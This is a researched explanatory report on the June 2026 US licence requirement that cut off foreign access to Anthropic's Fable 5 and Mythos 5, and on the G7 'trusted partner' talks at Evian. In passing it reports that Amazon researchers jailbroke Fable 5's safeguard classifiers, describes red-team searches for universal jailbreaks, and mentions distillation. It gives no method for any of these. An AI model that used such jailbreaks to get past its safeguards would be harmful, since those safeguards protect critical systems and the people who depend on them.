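# The G7 talks on "trusted partner" access to frontier US AI models, Evian, June 2026

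## Who could use the most capable US models before the summit?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable AI models. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer to comply. The G7 leaders held their annual summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that delegates and American officials met on the sidelines to discuss a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban.

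AI companies had been giving selected outsiders access to their strongest models since April, and a US executive order of 2 June already used the phrase "trusted partners", though not in the sense the diplomats meant. To understand what the allies wanted at Evian, it helps to know what access they had before the ban and who had approved it.

The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of France, the United States, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part but is not counted as an eighth member. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its declarations need every member's consent and are not binding, so only Washington, not the summit, could lift an American restriction. A summit is useful mostly because it brings leaders, ministers and their advisers together for a few days. The host country sets the agenda and the guest list. France's guests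 in 2026 included Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, which joined some of the discussions, according to Chan (2026) in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

### Remote access and model weights

UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* defines a frontier model as the most advanced AI model available at a given time. People in the field use the term a little more loosely, for the handful of models at or near that level.

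A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, retrain it and remove the developer's restrictions, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell remote access to their strongest models without releasing the weights. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and the customer gets the answer.

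The company can therefore refuse a customer, screen every request, keep a log, or end the service with almost no notice. A foreign bank or agency that had built its work around one of these models would have no copy to run on its own machines if the company cut off access. This is why an order to one firm in San Francisco could take effect worldwide within a day.

### Project Glasswing

The large American developers had usually sold their newest models to anyone who would pay. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to everyone willing to pay. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that this was because of the model's ability to hack. In a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In many cases, the model had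 also worked out how to exploit the flaw without human steering.

The same skill helps the people who have to repair the software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach a similar level before long, perhaps including some who would be less careful about who used it, so it set up Project Glasswing to let the owners of important software find and fix their flaws first. Eleven organisations, all American, joined Anthropic at the launch: Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model, which they reached remotely through Anthropic's own service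 or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Membership was by invitation, although maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate programme. Anthropic described what the members had in common only when it enlarged the project on 2 June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion depends on how much damage a break-in would do, regardless of a partner's nationality or its country's alliance with the United States.

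But the White House was also involved in the choice. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that it opposed a plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies, a story The Star carried as *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly objected because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". So the company was already discussing new members with officials a month before any executive order set out a procedure for it.

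The enlargement went ahead on 2 June, after what Anthropic called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were to join the roughly 50 already taking part. The newcomers included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors hardly represented in the first group.

That gives about 200 members. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) used this figure for the number of firms with access to Mythos in early June. The number of actual users was probably lower, because Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access, and only ten days passed between the announcement and the ban.

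### OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders

OpenAI faced the same problem but made GPT-5.5 generally available in April, restricting only its more dangerous uses. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes the three levels of access in the company's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, which stop it from answering dangerous requests or detect misuse. Security staff who pass OpenAI's vetting get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group of them, responsible for critical infrastructure, get a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests and comes with stricter identity checks and closer monitoring.

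OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. If a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on the flaw, the ordinary version refuses and offers a harmless way to check for it. The version for vetted defenders writes the attack but refuses to try it on a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carries it out. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more skilled.

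*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who said its abilities were roughly on a par with those of Mythos, and one major test had put Mythos narrowly ahead. By May, then, a defender outside Anthropic's Glasswing list could apply to OpenAI for a model close to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a Politico report of 11 May that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The EU was still pressing Anthropic for Mythos at the time.

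### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic moved to an arrangement much like OpenAI's, releasing one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as the members of Glasswing. Anthropic said the two versions share the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for signs of misuse. They flag requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would also flag harmless requests, but said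 they intervene in less than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, it said, Fable 5's performance is effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5. A few biology researchers were soon to get a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones in place. The company also planned a "trusted access program" with a more orderly application process for security organisations than Glasswing's, and it promised to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". Under a new condition for business customers of both versions, Anthropic would keep all their traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. A foreign government agency using Mythos 5 would therefore leave a month's record of its security work with an American company.

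Anthropic quickly reversed its position on safeguards when it released the model publicly. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. Anthropic still held that view on 2 June, when it announced the enlargement of Glasswing and wrote that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it called its new classifiers robust enough. It had already told customers in late May to expect models of this class within weeks.

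The evidence that the classifiers worked was decent but incomplete. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on all kinds of blocked requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought that ruling out such methods entirely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. The government issued its ban three days after the release. According to Martin, Anthropic's understanding was that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

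### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an order on frontier models the week before. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about defending American computer systems, but its third section covers the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would designate a model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers in the same 60 days.

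Under that framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. It could also let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to "select trusted partners that will have early access". The order therefore provides for early access by a small group that officials help choose, which is roughly what had already been happening with Glasswing.

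The order leaves open whether an ally could be one of the few trusted partners. It does not define the term, and it neither mentions nor excludes allied governments, foreign companies or international bodies. The stated aims of early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage, on giving infrastructure operators access to security tools and covered models, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, and the opening section refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort". The order was very likely written with American organisations in mind.

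Press accounts disagreed on how binding the order was. Martin described it as requiring federal vetting before release, whereas UPI called it voluntary. The text supports UPI, since the section ends with a clause that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. That clause covers only the framework, so the government could still use export-control law, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and it did so ten days later. The framework may not have been in place by the Evian summit, since the 60-day period ran until 1 August.

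Allies came up in the argument over an earlier draft, which would have asked for 90 days of government access. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned a reported industry worry that a window this long could keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The UK runs such tests through its AI Security Institute. Under the version Trump signed, a participating developer might still keep such a body waiting for up to 30 days, if a foreign tester counts as a trusted partner at all.

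### What allies had when the ban came

For three days, people in allied countries could use Fable 5 on the same terms as Americans. The ban took away both Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos, which was restricted. Most of the diplomacy before the summit concerned Mythos.

The Financial Times, in *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, named 14 of the countries new to Glasswing on 2 June, citing a person familiar with the matter. They included Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Britain already had a tester in Glasswing, so every G7 member had or was due to get some access to Mythos. India and South Korea were also on the list. Brazil and Kenya, the other two guests that Chan named, were not, but the list was incomplete. The newspaper also named NATO and two Belgium-based financial networks, Euroclear and Swift.

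Britain was furthest ahead in access because of its AI Security Institute. Until shortly before June, the institute was the only group outside the United States known to have Claude Mythos Preview. It had tested the model in April, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could attack weakly defended networks on its own. A government can learn from such testing what a model can do, but the country's banks and utilities still can't use the model to check their own systems.

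Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said in mid-April that British financial institutions would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But an AI adviser to the British government told Reuters after the ban that only a very small number of banks in Britain had received it, mainly the local operations of American lenders. This fits Rose and colleagues' report from Evian on 16 June that Anthropic had not made Mythos available to any European bank.

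Japan's three largest banks had a similar experience, but theirs shows more of Washington's role because they took their request for a private company's product to a member of the US cabinet. On 12 May their officials met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Japan, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them access, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A source told Reuters that they would have it by the end of the month (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). It is unclear whether they got access before the ban. The Financial Times was still listing Japan as a newcomer on 2 June, so access was probably delayed.

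A South Korean ministry official told The Korea Times (2026) that the state cybersecurity agency, KISA, had joined Glasswing and "secured access", but according to the same article, KISA was still expecting to receive the model itself. Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were also on the Financial Times' list of new members.

The European Union had been asking for access the longest, with the least result. In early May Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, confirmed contacts with Anthropic and said he wanted European companies to be able to test their defences against Mythos (The Star, *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*, 2026). EU officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of the month. On 1 June Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into Glasswing (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead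 of Wider Release*, 2026).

The Financial Times wrote a day later that ENISA had been "given access". But a source at ENISA told Pisonero Hernández, for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that access was "not yet confirmed", and another source said the two sides were still working out terms for using the model securely. Part of the difficulty, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems once European bodies ran the model on them. The offer was most likely still under negotiation on 12 June, and four days later Rose and colleagues wrote that the EU was still seeking access.

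Pisonero Hernández noted that from 2 August, the Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act would let it demand access to AI models from their providers. The American ban came seven weeks before that date.

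## What did Washington order on 12 June, and on what legal basis?

The order came in a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Washington did not publish it, but within a few days Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) described copies that their reporters had seen. The letter told Anthropic that it needed a licence, meaning the government's permission, before it gave any foreigner access to the two models, but it did not forbid such access outright. This matters for the trusted-partner idea because the department can grant licences, or waive the requirement for chosen customers, without a new law.

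### The letter and the shutdown

On 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not specify. The letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 p.m.

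People close to Anthropic presented the call as a surprise. One told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The first account is easier to believe, because no formal procedure for approving a model existed yet.

Lutnick's licence requirement applied until further notice and covered access "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. Anthropic and most of the press loosely called this a ban on foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in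 the United States. A French engineer in California with a green card could therefore have kept access, while a colleague on a temporary visa could not. Because the requirement also covered every destination abroad, on a literal reading an American logging in from Paris would have needed a licence too.

The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

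Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it did not know which of its users were foreign. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how companies had built the models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, so a request from an American firm's software might originate with an employee in another country. The order took effect at once and carried criminal penalties, which left Anthropic no time to work out who its foreign users were. Its weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

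With more time, Anthropic might have managed a narrower shutdown. During the ban it changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The explanation for the broader shutdown is more convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, than for Mythos 5, which only a couple of hundred organisations were due to receive. Anthropic knew those organisations by name, but it would still have had to find out which of their employees were foreign.

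### How serious was the risk?

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, according to the company. Anthropic also objected to treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall. It believes no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so applying that standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and open process and a sound technical basis.

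Some outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the official reaction seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had written. Anthropic had given her their report, but few other outsiders could comment on its contents. That Sunday, cybersecurity executives and experts sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. It had more than 80 signatures according to Reuters, and more than a hundred according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word", in a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

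Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, which is a different danger from the jailbreak. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics. Those accounts are consistent with the warning if Lutnick named a risk but gave no evidence for it.

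The risk was plausible. In April, Anthropic had held Mythos back because of its hacking skill, which would help an intelligence service break into foreign networks. The law firm Mayer Brown doubted much of the government's legal reasoning, but wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the finding of risk "has a factual basis in public record". A Chinese or Russian service could get access through a front company or a hacked customer in a friendly country, which is the best reason for a control that covers allies too.

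Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that unauthorised outsiders gained access to Mythos in April using information from a data breach. It also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that it blocks its products inside China.

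David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier run the White House's AI policy, gave the administration's account of the jailbreak on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and had "reluctantly" turned to export controls when Amodei refused. Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious, and expected the government to lift the restriction once Anthropic had repaired the flaw. But an official set a condition outside Anthropic's control, telling Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

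The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order, because Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to get around. A dispute over which organisations could use Mythos 5 seems a better explanation for that half of the ban. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get Mythos. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

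A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. By the time of the cutoff, the additions had damaged the government's trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If this reporting is right, Washington and Anthropic were arguing about which foreigners to trust with Mythos before Amazon found the jailbreak.

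Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House.

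Officials were less clear about why they restricted only Anthropic's models. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That is hard to reconcile with the view, reported in May, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable, although OpenAI gave that version only to vetted defenders. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was targeting the company again, which Sacks denied. A California court found one version of the Pentagon's designation unconstitutional in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills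 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The two powers Lutnick cited

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the export of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations' legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick cited one provision of each.

Section 4817 of the act covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments first identify these technologies together, through a process that includes public comment. The Commerce Department then controls their export under section 4817(b)(1). If it can't wait for a full regulation, it may use interim controls. The example in the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, is notifying an individual exporter of a licence requirement. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department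 had never used this power before.

The second stage depends on the first. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had gone through the interagency and public steps before it treated the two models as an emerging technology, and if not, what authority it had to skip them (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He was comparing it with an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments examine. His answer leaves it unclear when, or whether, anyone had formally identified Anthropic's models under section 4817.

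Section 744.22(b) of the regulations has a narrower purpose. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence work in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two further groups. None is a G7 member. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) recounts that the bureau created the section in January 2021, after Congress authorised controls on Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services.

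Both provisions let the department act through an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule. Just Security therefore saw nothing new in the tool, but its breadth this time had no precedent.

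A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence could in principle justify a licence requirement for a bank in Frankfurt, because the rule covers diversion, and goods often reach a forbidden buyer through a third country. But officials would normally need some reason to think that a sale to this bank, or at least this kind of sale, might result in diversion to China. The term "specific exports" also fits poorly with a requirement that covers every use of a model by every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown called a requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent".

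The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American company shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

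### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

These rules apply only if someone exports or releases an item that the regulations cover. Lutnick treated the models themselves as controlled technology and remote access to them as an export. Mayer Brown considered both positions new.

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the blueprint of a missile part. If Fable 5 is technology in this sense, it should be required for some controlled product, but Lutnick did not name one. The government had come closest to controlling models with the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only model weights and which the Trump administration abandoned.

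Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished three things the government might control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because whoever copies them has the technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them.

Controlling the answers would avoid this problem, since customers do receive those. An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might count as information necessary for a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole and did not mention answers. Most requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory would support blocking certain requests much better than blocking every foreigner. Rozenshtein thought the government could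 defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch dangerous requests. That argument depends on the disputed jailbreak.

On access, the strongest evidence against the order comes from BIS. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access alone is not a release of technology, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the reply but learns nothing about the model's weights or design.

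Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June, and the firm took it as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. But a bill that has passed only one chamber is rather weak evidence of what an existing statute means, and the bureau's own opinions count for more. Although BIS can depart from those opinions, a court would expect it to explain why, and Lutnick's letter apparently contained no explanation.

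The government's best answer is probably that access does give away part of the technology, because a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release. The comparison has some force, but Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way. A court might distinguish between a theoretical risk and something the company says is already happening.

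Anthropic would have had other defences. The regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, which might help with Fable 5, though this defence fits poorly with the argument that customers never receive the software. Anthropic could also have invoked the constitutional right to free speech, because courts have treated published computer code as a form of speech. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that this was one reason the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

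Another statute would not obviously have served Washington better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies more easily to remote access, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under it. But the act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

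Rozenshtein gave the mildest of these verdicts, calling the legal authority "plausible", but he published on the morning of 15 June, before the text of the letter was known, and was guessing at its legal basis. Mayer Brown's analysis and the Harvard Law Review essay, both written with knowledge of the provisions Lutnick had cited, were more sceptical. They judged the order strongest against foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest against customers who used the models over the internet, a group that included nearly everyone in the allied countries.

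### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It chose to work with the government, according to HSF Kramer, and it was probably right to think that officials could restore its sales faster than a judge. The company had also just filed confidentially to go public.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the sanctions law protects the model's output as informational material. It asked the court to annul the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion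 also signalled it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

The court never ruled on the case. Three days after Legion sued, Commerce exempted some users of Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of the lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

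The department has not given up the power it claimed. At the July hearing a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward when the executive order of 2 June is voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the order's procedure. On 3 August five senators asked the administration which legal authorities it would use for future restrictions, and whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States. In their letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, they also asked how the government would avoid cutting off users in allied countries, and requested an answer within 30 days.

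## What scheme did diplomats discuss at Evian, and how do we know?

The diplomats discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models that Washington had just closed to foreigners. Almost everything known about the idea comes from two reports of Tuesday 16 June, in the Financial Times and from Reuters, which both relied on anonymous sources. No government has published a text of the scheme, and there may never have been one.

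### The reports of 16 June

The Financial Times reported the story first, and the market-news service Newsquawk relayed its main points in *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. According to the newspaper, Lutnick "had talked about the proposal with European diplomats" on the sidelines of the summit. It cited "people familiar with the matter", who could be American officials, European officials or company staff.

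Reuters followed at about 20:50 French time. Rose and colleagues credited the Financial Times but had three diplomatic sources of their own, each of whom supplied a different piece:

- One said that a number of delegates had discussed the idea with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner.
- Another said that the partners could be countries or companies, and declined to be named because the talks were still going on.
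- The last said not to expect a statement on the matter on Wednesday, when technology was on the agenda.

GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, an updated version of the Reuters report, dated the dinner to Monday 15 June, three days after the ban. Lutnick was the obvious person to approach because he had sent the letter to Anthropic and his department could grant exceptions to it.

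The conversations with Lutnick are better documented than any discussion of the scheme among the leaders themselves. Reuters' headline said "G7 leaders" discussed the plan, but the source who described the dinner mentioned only delegates, so it is less clear whether any president or prime minister took part. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported on Wednesday that the French president had led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on deploying advanced models through "so-called trusted partners". But Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, attended that day's lunch with the leaders and said the suspension of Anthropic's models "wasn't addressed head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the leaders talked about access in general terms.

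Reuters did not say which countries its three unnamed diplomats represented, or whether they had talked to Lutnick themselves or heard from a colleague who had. Allied diplomats also had a motive for talking to reporters, because news that a scheme was under discussion put some pressure on Washington to agree to one and showed voters at home that their governments were doing something about the ban. So the sources may have made the talks sound more advanced than they were.

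The Financial Times and Reuters both placed Lutnick in talks with allied diplomats on the sidelines of the summit. The talks very likely took place, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports can't be treated as fully independent. The detail that partners could be companies as well as countries is less certain because it comes from a single person. Many other outlets repeated it, but they were mostly reprinting or rewriting Reuters. The leaders discussed access but, as predicted, agreed no joint declaration on it, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

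The reports also describe talks that were still under way. Diplomatic sources told The National (2026) on Wednesday that the conversations were "delicate and evolving", so the reported terms could have changed within a day of the dinner.

In a statement to Reuters, a White House official, also unnamed, neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had discussed an exemption. The official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing the security concerns with Anthropic's model. The Commerce Department did not immediately reply to Reuters.

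The best evidence on the record comes from Emmanuel Macron. On Wednesday a reporter asked him whether the allies had asked Trump to let them use Anthropic's newest models. Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, according to WOKV's Associated Press report, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). In his opening remarks that day, he also mentioned "many discussions" about frontier models with AI executives and the US administration, but did not use the phrase "trusted partners" (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He confirmed that he had asked for access but did not confirm a particular scheme.

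### What would an exemption have given a partner?

In the first version of their report, Rose and colleagues wrote that the trusted partners would "win an exemption" from the ban on non-US nationals. The ban would therefore have stayed in force for all other foreigners. In the updated version, they described the plan more cautiously as "potentially opening a path around restrictions". Neither report mentioned giving partners a copy of the model weights, a say in how Anthropic released its models, or a guarantee against being cut off again.

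Who would get access depends heavily on whether the partners were to be countries or companies. If France were a partner, the exemption might cover every French bank, hospital and software firm, and perhaps every French citizen. If the partners were companies, one French bank might get access while its competitor did not. "A limited number" could mean either the six other G7 members or a few dozen firms.

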